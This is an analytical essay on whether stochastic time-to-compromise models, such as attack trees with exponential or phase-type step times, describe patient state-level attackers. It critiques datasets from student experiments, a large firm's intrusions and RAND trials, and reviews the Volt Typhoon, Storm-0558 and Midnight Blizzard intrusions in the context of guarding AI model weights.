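# Do stochastic timing models fit patient, adaptive state-level attackers?

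## What does a stochastic timing model assume about an attack?

A stochastic timing model treats an attack on a computer system as a set of steps, each with a random duration. From these it computes the time to compromise, which is the time from a stated starting point until the attacker reaches the goal. Modellers report it as a mean (200 days, say) or as the probability that the attacker has finished by a given date (85% within a year). They offer these figures as a way to compare countermeasures and judge how fast a defender has to react.

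The mathematics comes from reliability engineering, which uses it to predict when machines and programs fail. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) proposed applying it to security, with breaches replacing failures and a population of attackers replacing ordinary use. They called the proposal tentative, and much of their paper deals with the problem that attackers act on purpose, whereas machines fail by accident.

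That difference matters most with a state-level attacker, a well-funded team that works for or with a government and can wait and pursue one target for years. Whether a random duration describes such a team's behavior well is a practical question for AI developers who guard model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

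### Attack trees and step times

Timing models commonly start from an attack tree, a diagram of the steps towards an attacker's goal. Arcile and André (2022), in *Timed automata as a formalism for expressing security*, explain that attack trees borrow their form from the fault trees of safety engineering. The goal is at the root, and logical gates split it into sub-goals until only basic actions remain, as the leaves.

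Arnold, Hermanns and colleagues (2014), in *Time-Dependent Analysis of Attacks*, assign a step time to the basic action at each leaf. The step time is a random duration X, which the analyst describes by its cumulative distribution function F(t) = P(X ≤ t), the probability that the action is complete by time t. The analysis works upwards from the leaves to the root, and each gate combines the step times below it by its own operation.

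| Gate | The attacker passes it when | Time taken | F(t) for two independent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | every step below is complete | maximum | F₁(t) · F₂(t) |
| OR | any one step below is complete | minimum | 1 − (1 − F₁(t)) · (1 − F₂(t)) |
| SEQ | the steps are complete, one after the other | sum | ∫₀ᵗ F₁(t − x) f₂(x) dx |

In the last row, f₂ is the density of the second step's time, the derivative of F₂. Arnold and colleagues illustrate all the gates with a bank robbery. The robber breaks in, opens the safe and escapes, and a sequence gate joins these steps in that order. He can cut the safe open or unlock it (OR). To unlock it he needs both a key and a combination, which he can pursue at the same time (AND). The unlocking time is the larger of the times for the key and the combination. The robbery takes the break-in time, plus the smaller of the cutting and unlocking times, plus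 the escape time.

These operations make assumptions about how attackers behave. An OR gate takes the minimum time over all the alternatives, as if the attacker started every route at the same moment and worked on them in parallel. If there are two routes, each with an exponential step time (defined below) of mean 180 days, the minimum has a mean of 90 days, but a team with only enough people for one route at a time would still need 180 on average. A sequence gate starts each step the moment the previous one ends, so if the attacker pauses between two steps, the modeller has to add the pause to the tree as a further step with its own duration.

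### The exponential distribution

The default choice for a step time is the exponential distribution, with F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt). The parameter λ is the rate, and the mean is 1/λ, so a step with a mean of 180 days has a rate of 1/180 per day. The exponential distribution is memoryless: time already spent says nothing about the time still needed. For any times s and t,

P(X > s + t | X > s) = P(X > s + t) / P(X > s)
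= e^(−λ(s + t)) / e^(−λs) = e^(−λt) = P(X > t).

In this model, an attacker who has tried and failed to get in for 180 days can expect to need another 180 days, the same as on the first day. The exponential distribution is the only continuous distribution with this property.

We can state the same fact using the hazard rate, h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t)), which is the chance per unit of time that a step finishes now, given that it has not finished yet. For the exponential distribution, the hazard rate is λe^(−λt) / e^(−λt) = λ, a constant.

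Littlewood and colleagues trace the assumption that a step has a constant hazard rate to software reliability. There, a program receives a long stream of inputs, each with the same small chance of causing a failure. The number of inputs until the next failure then follows a geometric distribution, which becomes exponential in the limit. The result still holds if the chances are unequal and successive inputs depend on each other a little, as long as the chance of failure does not drift with time.

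An attacker's hazard rate probably does change over time, which would violate the memoryless property. It can rise as the attacker learns. In one of their examples, an attacker works through a finite list of n candidate passwords without repeating any, so after m failures the next guess succeeds with probability 1/(n − m), which rises with every failure. The hazard rate can also fall as the attacker loses patience. They expect attackers to abandon a line of attack once its possibilities look exhausted, which lowers that line's hazard rate.

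### A worked example, and how stages build other shapes

Suppose an attacker wants a copy of a developer's model weights and has to complete two steps in order: entry into the developer's network, then theft. Entry takes 180 days on average and theft takes 20, and both step times are exponential and independent. The figures are invented and describe no real attacker or developer. The sequence formula gives

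F(t) = 1 − (9/8) e^(−t/180) + (1/8) e^(−t/20).

The attacker succeeds with probability about 7.6% by day 30 and about 85% by day 365. The median time to success is 146 days, while the mean is 200 because a long tail of slow attacks raises it. The choice of gate matters most at the early dates. If the modeller had joined the two steps with an AND gate, so that theft began on day 0 alongside entry, the probability would have risen to 11.9% by day 30 but only to 87% by day 365.

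Each exponential step in this example is memoryless, meaning its hazard rate is constant, but the attack as a whole is not. Its hazard rate starts at zero, since nobody can finish two steps instantly. It reaches about 0.42% per day at day 30 and then rises slowly towards 0.56%, the rate of the slower step.

Phase-type distributions generalise this method. A Markov chain is a process that jumps between states, where the next jump depends only on the present state. A phase-type distribution describes how long such a chain takes to reach its final state. The probability that the chain has reached that state by time t is F(t) = 1 − α e^(At) **1**, where α lists the probabilities of starting in each unfinished state, A holds the rates of movement among those states, and **1** is a column of ones. In the worked example, α is (1, 0) and A has the rows (−1/180, 1/180) and (0, −1/20).

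The simplest member of the family after the exponential is the Erlang distribution, which describes k stages in a row, all with the same rate. Suppose entry consists of four stages averaging 45 days each instead of a single stage averaging 180. The mean time for the whole attack is still 200 days, but the probability of success by day 30 falls from 7.6% to about 0.1%, and the probability by day 365 rises from 85% to about 94%. So an analyst who knows only the mean knows very little about the chance of success in the first month, which may be the month the defender cares about.

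With enough stages, phase-type distributions can approximate any continuous distribution of waiting times as closely as the analyst likes. Arnold and colleagues rely on this result, and on the fact that the maximum, minimum and sum of phase-type times are also phase-type, so every step of the calculation produces another phase-type distribution. However, the models can become very large. An Erlang time with k stages has a standard deviation equal to its mean divided by √k, so a delay with a mean of 90 days and a standard deviation of 9 days requires 100 stages. For a payment system with more than 90 basic steps, Arnold and colleagues estimated about 10¹⁰ states before compression, and they completed the analysis by splitting the tree into nine parts.

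### How modellers set the rates

An analyst with records of how long a step took in past attacks can fit a distribution to them. Arnold and colleagues recommend a program that returns the best-matching mixture of Erlang distributions. But fitting requires a good number of recorded attacks, and Littlewood and colleagues advised beginning with systems of modest security because only those would yield enough breaches to study. A state-level campaign against one AI developer would yield too few.

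Without data, the analyst can ask an expert for the mean time t and use exp(1/t), the exponential distribution with rate 1/t. Arnold and colleagues defend this by maximum entropy. Entropy, here −∫ f(x) ln f(x) dx, measures the uncertainty in a density f, and the exponential has the most entropy of all densities on positive times with a given mean. The argument is sound, but it concerns what the analyst knows and is not evidence that attackers behave in a memoryless way. If the expert says "180 days on average, and certainly not in the first two weeks", the maximum-entropy distribution becomes a fixed delay of 14 days followed by an exponential with a mean of 166 days, and the total time is no longer memoryless. Arnold and colleagues add that other attack models use the exponential by default, including the one Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) drew from intrusion experiments in *A quantitative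 model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*.

A modeller may also start from a success probability. Kumar, Guck and Stoelinga (2015), in *Time Dependent Analysis with Dynamic Counter Measure Trees*, take the probability p that a step succeeds and a time t, and solve 1 − e^(−λt) = p to get

λ = −ln(1 − p) / t.

A 10% chance of success (p) within 30 days (t) gives a rate of 0.0035 per day and hence a mean of 285 days. Kumar and colleagues describe p as the eventual probability of success, but the exponential curve reaches p at time t and keeps rising to 1. A step that fails nine times in ten, however long the attacker has, is therefore modeled as one that always succeeds eventually. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that, in their model, an attacker with enough time always reaches the goal. A curve that levels off below 1 would avoid this, but they leave steps that may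 never happen to future work.

The formula is still in use. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) builds it into a toolchain that recalculates the risk to a robotic system while the system runs. The toolchain takes p from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a given software flaw. The paper defines this score as the chance of exploitation within twelve months of disclosure, but sets the exponential curve to reach that probability after 30 days. For a score of 10%, the mean time to exploitation is 285 days with the 30-day window and nine and a half years with the twelve-month window. The score also covers exploitation by anyone, anywhere, and the toolchain leaves out attacker profiles, partly out of a reasonable concern that inaccurate ones can create a false sense of security. As a result, the rate does not distinguish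 a patient intelligence service from an amateur.

### Shape, fixity and independence

Critics of timing models usually object to the assumption of an exponential distribution. It is the easiest of the three assumptions to drop, and the other two remain without it.

The exponential assumption fixes the shape of each step's time distribution by holding its hazard rate constant. Jonsson, Andersson and Asmussen (1995), in *An Attempt to Quantitative Modelling of Behavioural Security*, already described non-exponential rates as the normal case in security applications and proposed phase-type stages to handle them. These stages can represent almost any other distribution with a larger calculation, which is enough if the only objection is that real step times are not memoryless.

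A model with repaired distribution shapes still assumes that each step time follows a distribution that the analyst chooses before the attack and that does not change during it. Phase-type stages only give the analyst more distributions to choose from. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that any fixed description of an attacker's behaviour would hold, since attackers learn about the particular system and invent attacks that neither they nor the owner had imagined at the outset. Jonsson and colleagues argued more bluntly that the attacking process involves planning and strategic reasoning, which makes it hard to describe with a simple random time. They still thought it plausible that a time variable could describe how the system behaves under attack, once defences and recovery are included.

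Littlewood and colleagues reply that a probability can express the owner's uncertainty without implying that the attacker acts at random. The attacker knows what she will try next and the owner does not, so they can properly assign different probabilities to the same event. On that reading, the distribution of a step time expresses the owner's belief. But a belief about an opponent should change when the opponent's situation changes, and a fixed distribution cannot represent that change.

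The formulas in the table also assume that step durations are independent, meaning that how long one step takes carries no information about how long another takes. Suppose two parallel steps each have a 50% chance of being complete by day 30. The formula for an AND gate gives a 25% chance that both are complete by then. But if one team does both steps, and its skill determines whether both are quick or both are slow, the true chance can be as high as 50%. In the same case, the formula for an OR gate gives a 75% chance that at least one step is complete, while the true chance can be as low as 50%.

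The model also assumes that the attacker's step times don't depend on what the defender does. Kumar and colleagues include a defender in the tree as countermeasures that detect an attack and then mitigate it, each after its own exponential delay. A countermeasure can block a step, but it can't make the attacker slow down, change route or start again, because the rates of the attack steps stay the same whatever the defender has done. Arcile and André survey another kind of model, including some that represent the attacker and defender as separate automata and so let the attacker make choices.

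These assumptions matter even if nobody takes the absolute numbers seriously. Arnold and colleagues grant that realistic timing data are hard to get and that attackers are notoriously unpredictable, and they recommend their method for "what if" questions. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* likewise advises readers to watch how the mean time changes and ignore its absolute value. Such comparisons do cancel some errors, for instance when every rate is wrong by the same factor. However, they rely more on fixity and independence, because they change one part of the tree and hold the rest constant.

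In one case study by Arnold and colleagues, a student wants to steal an exam, and the school can either buy lockers for the papers or forbid staff to send exams by email. The analysis deletes the branches that each measure blocks, leaves the speed of every remaining branch unchanged, and recomputes F(t). It finds that the email rule cuts the risk within a 12-hour school day by a third, more than the lockers do. A student who heard of the new rule would presumably spend the freed hours on the remaining routes, so the benefit would be smaller than a third. How much smaller depends on the student, and the tree contains no information about that.

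### Working time and calendar time

A rate "per day" is ambiguous because it can refer to working time, the hours an attacker spends on the attack, or calendar time, the days that pass while the attack is under way. A step that takes 40 hours of work takes one week of calendar time if the team works on it full time, and a year if the team first puts it aside for 51 weeks.

Littlewood and colleagues thought this the hardest part of the analogy with reliability. A system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach, so elapsed time is a poor measure of how much attack a system has faced. They proposed measuring security against the attacker's effort, which includes money, skill and preparation as well as hours. The attacker may make this effort away from the target, or even before the target exists. To give the owner an answer in calendar time, an analyst needs two random processes: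 breaches as a function of effort, and effort as a function of time. Littlewood and colleagues confined themselves to the first, partly because it is hard to find out how effort builds up over time.

The worked example treats its 180 and 20 days as calendar days, and so makes an unstated assumption about when the team works, which had been left open. Suppose the expert who supplied the figures meant working days. If W(t) is the number of days the team has worked by calendar day t, and the team's schedule is independent of its luck, the probability of success by day t is F(W(t)). A team that works every day has W(t) = t, and the earlier figures still hold. If the same team works for 30 days and then stops for a year, its probability of success is 7.6% on day 30 and still 7.6% on day 395. The pause changes W, which the attacker chooses, but not the difficulty of the target.

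State-level attackers can use that freedom in several ways. They can wait, delaying a step they are able to take. They can pre-position, gaining access well before they intend to use it and keeping it, so entry may have happened before the defender starts timing. Some retry after the defender finds and removes them, perhaps knowing more than they did the first time. They can also act when the people who would notice are away, in which case the hazard rate follows the defender's calendar.

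## What measurements support memoryless attack times?

Modellers who give an empirical reason for exponential step times often cite one experiment from the 1990s, in which students attacked a computer system at a Swedish university. The exponential distribution fits larger, more recent datasets badly, though part of the misfit may come from how researchers selected the records.

### Students attacking a Unix system

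*Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes the pilot for that experiment. The attackers were final-year engineering students who worked with computers in their spare time and already had ordinary accounts on the target, a network of 22 workstations and a file server. The administrator occasionally searched the server's error messages for signs of intruders, and otherwise acted when something broke or a user complained. The experimenters wanted to record the attackers' effort instead of elapsed time, but the pilot's main purpose was to find out whether such an experiment could work.

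For *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson had 12 pairs of students attack one Unix system and recorded 59 breaches. They sorted the working times between breaches into six classes and used a chi-square test to compare the number of times in each class with the number an exponential distribution predicts. The times were consistent with that distribution.

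*Security intrusion process* (Jonsson, 1997) divides an attack into three phases, and the exponential times belong only to the second, the standard attack phase. In the first, the learning phase, attackers are still getting to know the system and rarely succeed. The paper attributes any breach in this phase to luck. In the standard attack phase, attackers try known methods, and breaches come much more often. By the innovative phase, they have used up the known methods and have to invent new ones, so success becomes rare again.

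So even by Jonsson and Olovsson's account, the time from when a team starts work to its first breach is not memoryless, because the learning phase comes first. The restriction to the standard phase matters more for a state-level attacker. If a developer has closed off every known method, such a team has only the innovative phase left, and the experiment provides no distribution for that phase. Later modellers have not always distinguished the phases. Houmb and Sallhammar (2005), in *Modeling system integrity of a security critical system using Colored Petri Nets*, note that only the standard phase appeared to be exponential. They propose using the learning phase to model the delay before an attack begins and the standard phase to model the time until it succeeds, and they leave the innovative phase out of their model.

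The test was also weak. Suppose the experimenters sorted the 59 intervals into six classes that are equally likely under an exponential distribution, and tested at the usual 5% level. If every breach had required two consecutive exponential stages with equal means, the test would have missed this about one time in three. It would usually have missed a milder departure from the exponential. For example, the Weibull distribution, with survival function P(X > t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ), has a hazard rate that falls over time when the shape κ is below 1. With κ = 0.8, the test would have missed the fall about three times in four.

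### A model with borrowed figures

The student experiment also supplied a number to McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*. They estimate how long an attacker needs to gain a given level of privilege on one component of a system, and they combine three subprocesses:

- If the attacker already has a working tool for a known weakness, the time follows a beta distribution, which has a fixed maximum, with a mean of one working day.
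- If there is a known weakness but the attacker has no tool for it, the time follows a gamma distribution with a mean of 5.8 days for each weakness tried.
- If neither route works, the attacker waits for a new weakness, and these arrive at a constant rate, one every 30.42 days on average.

Only the third subprocess is memoryless, and its evidence concerns the discovery of weaknesses. An earlier study of operating systems could not reject a constant discovery rate. The 5.8 days is the average delay between the announcement of a weakness and the release of code that exploits it. The one-day mean lies between the students' four hours per breach and another writer's remark that preparation takes a few days, and McQueen and colleagues call their choice somewhat arbitrary. They also say they did not validate the first two distributions. The shapes of the distributions do not affect their results,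 because the analysis uses only the means.

The formula for the third subprocess is inconsistent with the exponential distribution it is based on. McQueen and colleagues subtract half of the 30.42 days because they assume an attacker starts, on average, midway between two discoveries. This would be right if discoveries came at even intervals, but if they come at a constant random rate, the process is memoryless and the expected wait from any starting moment is the full 30.42 days. For an expert attacking a component with no known weaknesses, the published formula gives 21 days, while the version consistent with the exponential distribution gives 36.

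Modellers still work this way. In *Estimating Time-To-Compromise for Industrial Control System Attack Techniques Through Vulnerability Data*, Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt (2023) calculate times from an equation and vulnerability records. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) assumes that the time each exploit takes along an attack path is exponentially distributed.

### One firm's computers over almost three years

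Holm (2014), in *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System*, tested the exponential assumption on 203,025 intrusions that one firm detected on its 261,757 computers. He fitted five distributions and compared them by Akaike score (lower is better), which is 2p − 2 ln L, where p is the number of fitted parameters and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted distribution. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time is normally distributed, scored best for the time between compromises of the same computer, and the generalized Pareto distribution scored best for the time to a computer's first compromise.

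Pareto distributions are known for heavy tails, in which very long times are far more common than under an exponential. Holm's fit is not of that kind. The generalized Pareto has the survival function

P(X > t) = (1 + kt/σ)^(−1/k)

and the hazard rate 1/(σ + kt). A positive k gives a falling hazard rate and a heavy tail, k = 0 gives the exponential, and a negative k gives a rising hazard rate and a latest possible time. Holm's k for first compromises is −0.09. Some textbooks define k with the opposite sign, but his fitted means agree with σ/(1 − k), the mean of the version above, so the negative value does mean a light tail. With a mean of 171 days, σ is about 186 days, and the hazard rate rises from 0.54% per day at the start to 0.65% after a year. This is only a small departure from the exponential, and it runs against the idea that a few attacks take extremely long.

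Holm's selection of records may have affected both fits. He counted only computers compromised within the study window, and only gaps longer than seven days. The consequences below are inferences from his figures, not his findings.

If a computer has not been compromised by the last day of a study, its time to compromise, X, is censored. The analyst knows only that X exceeds L, the length of the study window, and can include the computer in the likelihood as P(X > L). Leaving such computers out produces a truncated sample, which contains only times shorter than L. An analyst who fits an ordinary distribution to that sample will underestimate the mean.

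Leaving out the uncompromised computers probably lowers the mean in Holm's data a lot. There were fewer intrusions than computers, so at least 22% of the computers had none. If every computer was in use for about 1,000 days, the firm detected one intrusion per 1,290 days of computer use, and a constant-rate model that included the uncompromised computers would put the mean at about three and a half years. Even if the average computer was in use for only half that time, the mean would be about 640 days, nearly four times Holm's 171.

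Truncation also distorts the hazard rate. Suppose first compromises really do occur at a constant rate λ. Among the computers compromised before day L, the hazard rate at day t is then

λ / (1 − e^(−λ(L − t))),

which rises without limit as t approaches L, because every computer in the sample must be compromised before the window closes. With a true mean of 1,000 days and a window of 1,000 days, the apparent hazard rate is 0.16% per day at the start, 0.25% at day 500 and 1.05% at day 900. A negative k can therefore come from perfectly memoryless intrusions.

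The seven-day rule affects the comparison for repeat compromises. Suppose the gaps are exponential with a mean of 60 days. By the memoryless property, gaps longer than seven days average 67 days. An ordinary exponential with that mean predicts that 10% of gaps end within the first week, but the filtered data contain none. In a sample of 100,000 gaps, this mismatch makes the ordinary exponential's Akaike score about 22,000 points worse than that of an exponential starting on day seven, even though the underlying process is exactly exponential. A lognormal density starts at zero and rises to a peak, so the empty first week worsens its fit much less. To tell whether the lognormal's advantage is real, an analyst would have to start every distribution on day seven and repeat the comparison.

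Holm also found that successive compromises come faster, with an average of 171 days to the first and another 67 to the second. Perhaps the first compromise leaves the computer weaker, or some users keep taking the same risks. Truncation also contributes, because the second gap has to fit into what remains of the window. Suppose computers suffer intrusions at a constant rate averaging one per window. The first gap then averages 42% of the window among computers with at least one intrusion, and the second averages 30% among those with at least two. That is a fall of 27% without any change in the computers or the attackers. Holm found a fall of 61%, so truncation at this rate would explain less than half of it. Differences between computers would explain more, since those compromised a second time tend to be the vulnerable ones. None of this measures whether an attacker learns between attempts,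 because the records do not follow individual attackers.

Holm's paper includes a second, much smaller dataset of 34 intrusions by professional testers in a defence exercise. Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson had studied these intrusions earlier for another purpose in *Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks* (2012). The testers are probably closer in skill to a state-level team than the students were. The exponential scores −86.4 and the Pareto −88.6. This difference of 2.2 gives odds of about three to one in favour of the Pareto (e^(2.2/2) ≈ 3), which is too weak to choose between the two distributions.

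Sample size probably explains part of the pattern across these studies, since tests on small samples can seldom rule out an exponential distribution and tests on very large ones will reject it for slight departures. US Army researchers saw something similar in intrusion reports from a company that monitors other organisations' networks. According to Design World's *Army researchers discover strong burstiness in detection of cyber intrusions*, they tested whether the reports followed a Poisson process, in which events occur at a constant rate and the gaps between them are exponential. For at least some organisations, the reports clearly did not follow one and came in bursts. Military Embedded Systems adds that the burstiness was most visible in the datasets with the most intrusions. But each report is dated by when an analyst detected the infection, so the analysts' working patterns may have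 caused some of the bursts.

### How a mixture of targets imitates a changing attacker

Pooling targets of different difficulty produces a falling hazard rate, even if every attack on every target is memoryless. Even a real fall in pooled data therefore does not by itself show that attackers slow down, lose interest or run out of ideas.

Suppose a fraction pᵢ of the targets has a constant hazard rate λᵢ. The survival function of the whole group is the average of the separate ones:

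S(t) = Σ pᵢ e^(−λᵢt).

*Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) uses the same rule for a fleet of hard drives in which a fraction follows one lifetime distribution and the rest another. The paper contrasts such a fleet with a single drive that has competing causes of failure, where the hazard rates add. The rates also add for an attacker who works on several routes into one target at once, so if the time to succeed by each route is exponential, the total hazard rate is constant.

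For the mixture, the hazard rate is −S′(t)/S(t), or

h(t) = Σ wᵢ(t) λᵢ, with wᵢ(t) = pᵢ e^(−λᵢt) / S(t).

The weight wᵢ(t) is the share of type i among the targets that are still uncompromised at time t. The hazard rate of the group is thus the average rate among the survivors. Differentiating gives

h′(t) = −[Σ wᵢλᵢ² − (Σ wᵢλᵢ)²].

The term in brackets is the variance of the rates among the surviving targets. A variance is never negative, so the group's hazard rate falls as long as those rates differ.

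If half the targets take 30 days on average to compromise and half take 300, the group's hazard rate starts at 1.83% per day. It falls to 1.20% at day 30, 0.52% at day 90 and 0.35% at day 180, then levels off at 0.33%, the rate of the hard targets. The rate falls because the easy targets drop out sooner, even though every attacker keeps the same pace. By day 90, easy targets make up only 6% of those left.

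If the rates follow a gamma distribution with shape a, the mixture is a generalized Pareto with k = 1/a, which is always positive. Mixing alone therefore cannot produce Holm's k of −0.09. His computers surely differed in vulnerability, which would have raised k, while truncation lowered it. The two effects may have partly cancelled in the fitted value.

Researchers have recently had the same argument about AI agents, with time measured by task length. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent working on a long task has a constant chance of failing per unit of task length, defined as the time a human would need. Later analyses fitted Weibull curves and found falling hazard rates, with a shape parameter near 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that curves fitted across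 many tasks cannot distinguish a hazard that falls during a task from differences between tasks. Researchers can distinguish the two by running the same task repeatedly.

For attacks, the equivalent of repeated runs would be many comparable teams attacking the same target. Jonsson and Olovsson came closest because all their pairs attacked the same system, although the pairs differed in ability.

### Attack times since 2025

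No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared how well different distributions fit recorded attack times for skilled human intruders or for AI systems attacking real networks. Recent studies measure related quantities.

*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) compares a constant hazard rate with a Weibull hazard rate calibrated on vulnerabilities with known exploitation. The Weibull rate falls as a vulnerability ages. Time is measured from the start of the vulnerability, and the rate covers all possible attackers together. The mixture argument applies again, because if attackers exploit the most attractive vulnerabilities early, the remaining older ones will look safer as a group. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) fits Weibull, lognormal and log-logistic models to the robustness of language models under adversarial attack, so it applies survival analysis to an attack but not to a network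 intrusion.

Other studies report the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates this time for each task in its narrow cyber suite and then tests whether a model completes the task. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025) similarly fits curves of success against human task time. A result such as "50% success on three-hour tasks" does not show how long an attack takes, because the three hours are the human expert's time and the model may take minutes or fail.

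Some of the human times are also unrepresentative. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* pointed out that times from one set of hacking competitions record the fastest team to solve each problem, and the author agreed that this could have biased the results. Such a bias would depend on the number of teams. If 50 equally able teams had exponential solving times, the fastest would take on average one fiftieth of the mean time.

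RAND, a research institute, timed people directly in a randomised trial of the effect of access to AI. Its *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes 157 participants with less than expert skill who worked on cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* mentions an eight-hour limit on participants, so the times of those who had not finished by then are censored. Ignoring these people would badly distort a fitted rate. If solving times were exponential with a mean of 24 hours, 28% of participants would finish within eight hours, and their average time would be 3.8 hours.

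RAND also found that people with no cyber expertise can now use AI agents to solve all of the harder challenges that most participants using chatbots from August 2025 had failed to solve. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate by Lyptus Research that the length of offensive tasks AI systems can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. A step time measured one year may therefore be badly out of date the next, even if the exponential shape is right.

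### Which attackers and which clocks the data cover

| Data | Attackers | What the clock measures |
|---|---|---|
| Jonsson and Olovsson, 59 breaches | Pairs of students attacking one system | Working time between breaches |
| Holm, 203,025 intrusions | Anyone whose intrusion the firm detected | Calendar time between compromises of a computer, or to the first one |
| Holm and colleagues, 34 intrusions | Professional testers | Time during a defence exercise |
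| Design World, intrusion reports | Anyone whom the monitoring company's analysts detected | Calendar time between reports |
| *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* | Anyone who exploits a vulnerability | Age of the vulnerability |
| RAND, 157 participants | People below expert level | Time allowed for set challenges |

None of these datasets isolates state-level attackers. Holm's records may include some but do not identify them, and these attackers are also the most likely to be missing. If a team stayed hidden until the study ended, the computer it had broken into would be counted as uncompromised. This omission is realistic because known state intrusions have often gone unnoticed for months.

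How these studies measure time is a separate problem. Holm counts calendar days from a starting point without any sign that an attacker is interested in the computer, so the counts combine the time before an attack with the time the attack takes. The student experiment measures working time but leaves out pauses. Neither shows how much work a state-level attacker does or how that work is scheduled, so an analyst who gives such an attacker an exponential step time is assuming it for convenience. Holm's lognormal or Pareto distribution would be little better, because both describe a different population of attackers and their shapes may partly reflect how the records were selected.

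## How have state intrusions on record used time?

Government advisories and reports from investigating companies give dates for individual intrusions by state-level attackers. These cases are few and not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a rate, but they show how particular teams used the days between entering a network and reaching a goal.

A long interval between entry and discovery can mean that the attackers worked slowly the whole time, that they finished preparing and then waited on purpose, or that they did everything they wanted in the first month and the victim noticed a year later. To show deliberate waiting, an investigator needs evidence that the attackers could have acted earlier and didn't, or that they fixed a date in advance, and most published intervals come without such evidence.

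### Access held for years

The best evidence of deliberate waiting concerns Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government attributes to China. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, other US agencies and four allied governments described its intrusions at communications, energy, transport and water organisations in a joint warning, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024). The US agencies found signs that the group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. They assess with high confidence that it was positioning itself to disrupt physical equipment, and they are concerned that it could use its access to do so if geopolitical tensions or a military conflict arose.

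The agencies infer this from the group's behaviour. Its choice of victims made little sense for ordinary espionage. Once inside, it studied the network and did very little else, and industry investigators saw it take login credentials but no other data. In some cases it could already reach control systems, and in one confirmed case it had moved to one and was in a position to move to a second. A team that was merely slow would have used that access when it got it.

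The group also worked to keep its access current, returning to the same organisations over several years. At one victim it probably took credentials from three servers within four years, and at another it took them twice in nine months. In one confirmed case, an industry partner saw it taking credentials at regular intervals. Regular intervals are very unlike exponential ones, whose standard deviation equals their mean.

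The inference about intent could still be wrong. The group deleted some logs, so investigators may have missed activity. A quiet intruder may also have lost interest in a victim, though that is unlikely for a team that kept returning to renew its credentials. The bigger limitation for a modeller is that CISA describes preparation for disruption but no actual disruption, so the time from entry to the final goal has no recorded end. The five years are a lower bound on how long the group held access.

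### A stolen key with an unknown history

The case of Storm-0558, another group with ties to China, shows how hard it can be to tell whether an attacker stored access for later use or the evidence is incomplete. In May and June 2023 the group used a cryptographic signing key stolen from Microsoft to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. According to the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses and assigned teams to test them, but does not know how or when the group obtained the key.

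The group was in Microsoft's corporate network sometime between April and August 2021, and Microsoft thinks that intrusion is probably connected to the later one. If the group took the key then, it held it for 20 to 25 months before the first known use on May 15, 2023. But Microsoft gave the Board no specific evidence for the connection, only the reasoning that it knew of no other intrusion by this group into its network. Microsoft had earlier published a detailed account (Microsoft, 2023) in which the key leaked into the corporate network in April 2021. Two months later it told the Board that the account was inaccurate, and it issued a public correction in March 2024. Without the 2021 connection, the only firm limits are the key's creation in 2016 and its use in 2023, so the group may have held it for days or for years.

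Even if the group held the key for 20 to 25 months, that would not show it was waiting. The key should have opened only consumer accounts, and Microsoft does not know when the group discovered that it also opened organisations' accounts. The group may have spent most of two years on research, or it may have made the discovery in the spring of 2023 and acted within days. A modeller would describe the interval as one slow step in the first case, and as stored access followed by a quick step in the second.

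Holding the key was also risky because it would become useless once Microsoft retired it. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, before the earliest date of the suspected theft, but postponed the retirement.

The starting point is also uncertain. Microsoft believes that the group compromised an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a 5G technology company, before Microsoft finished buying it in April 2020. The group apparently chose the engineer for expertise in 5G and advanced networking. About a year after the purchase, the group was inside Microsoft. If Microsoft is right, the group first attacked another company, and the purchase gave it a route into Microsoft. Timing the intrusion from the first action against Microsoft would then leave out at least a year.

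### Attackers who carry on after discovery

Midnight Blizzard, which Microsoft identifies as a Russian state-sponsored group, began stealing information from Microsoft executives in November 2023, according to the news site CIO Dive. Microsoft detected the attack on January 12, 2024, so the group had between six and ten weeks before discovery. The campaign continued after detection. Microsoft (2024) reported in March that the group was using what it had stolen to gain, or try to gain, further access, and that it had reached some source code repositories and internal systems. Some kinds of attempt were up to ten times as frequent in February as in January.

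The tenfold increase in some kinds of attempt shows that the group put in more effort after it was discovered, but the daily chance of success did not necessarily rise tenfold. The group also had more information than when it started, because it kept what it had taken.

Storm-0558 came back even faster. Microsoft invalidated the stolen key on June 24, 2023, and almost immediately saw the group try other ways into the same mailboxes, which it took as a sign that its fix had worked. The Cyber Safety Review Board also reports that Microsoft believes an earlier disruption of the group's infrastructure had forced it to use a simpler set-up in 2023, one that investigators could identify more easily once they knew about the intrusion. The attack trees described earlier cannot represent this effect, because a countermeasure in such a tree does not change the rates of the attacker's other steps.

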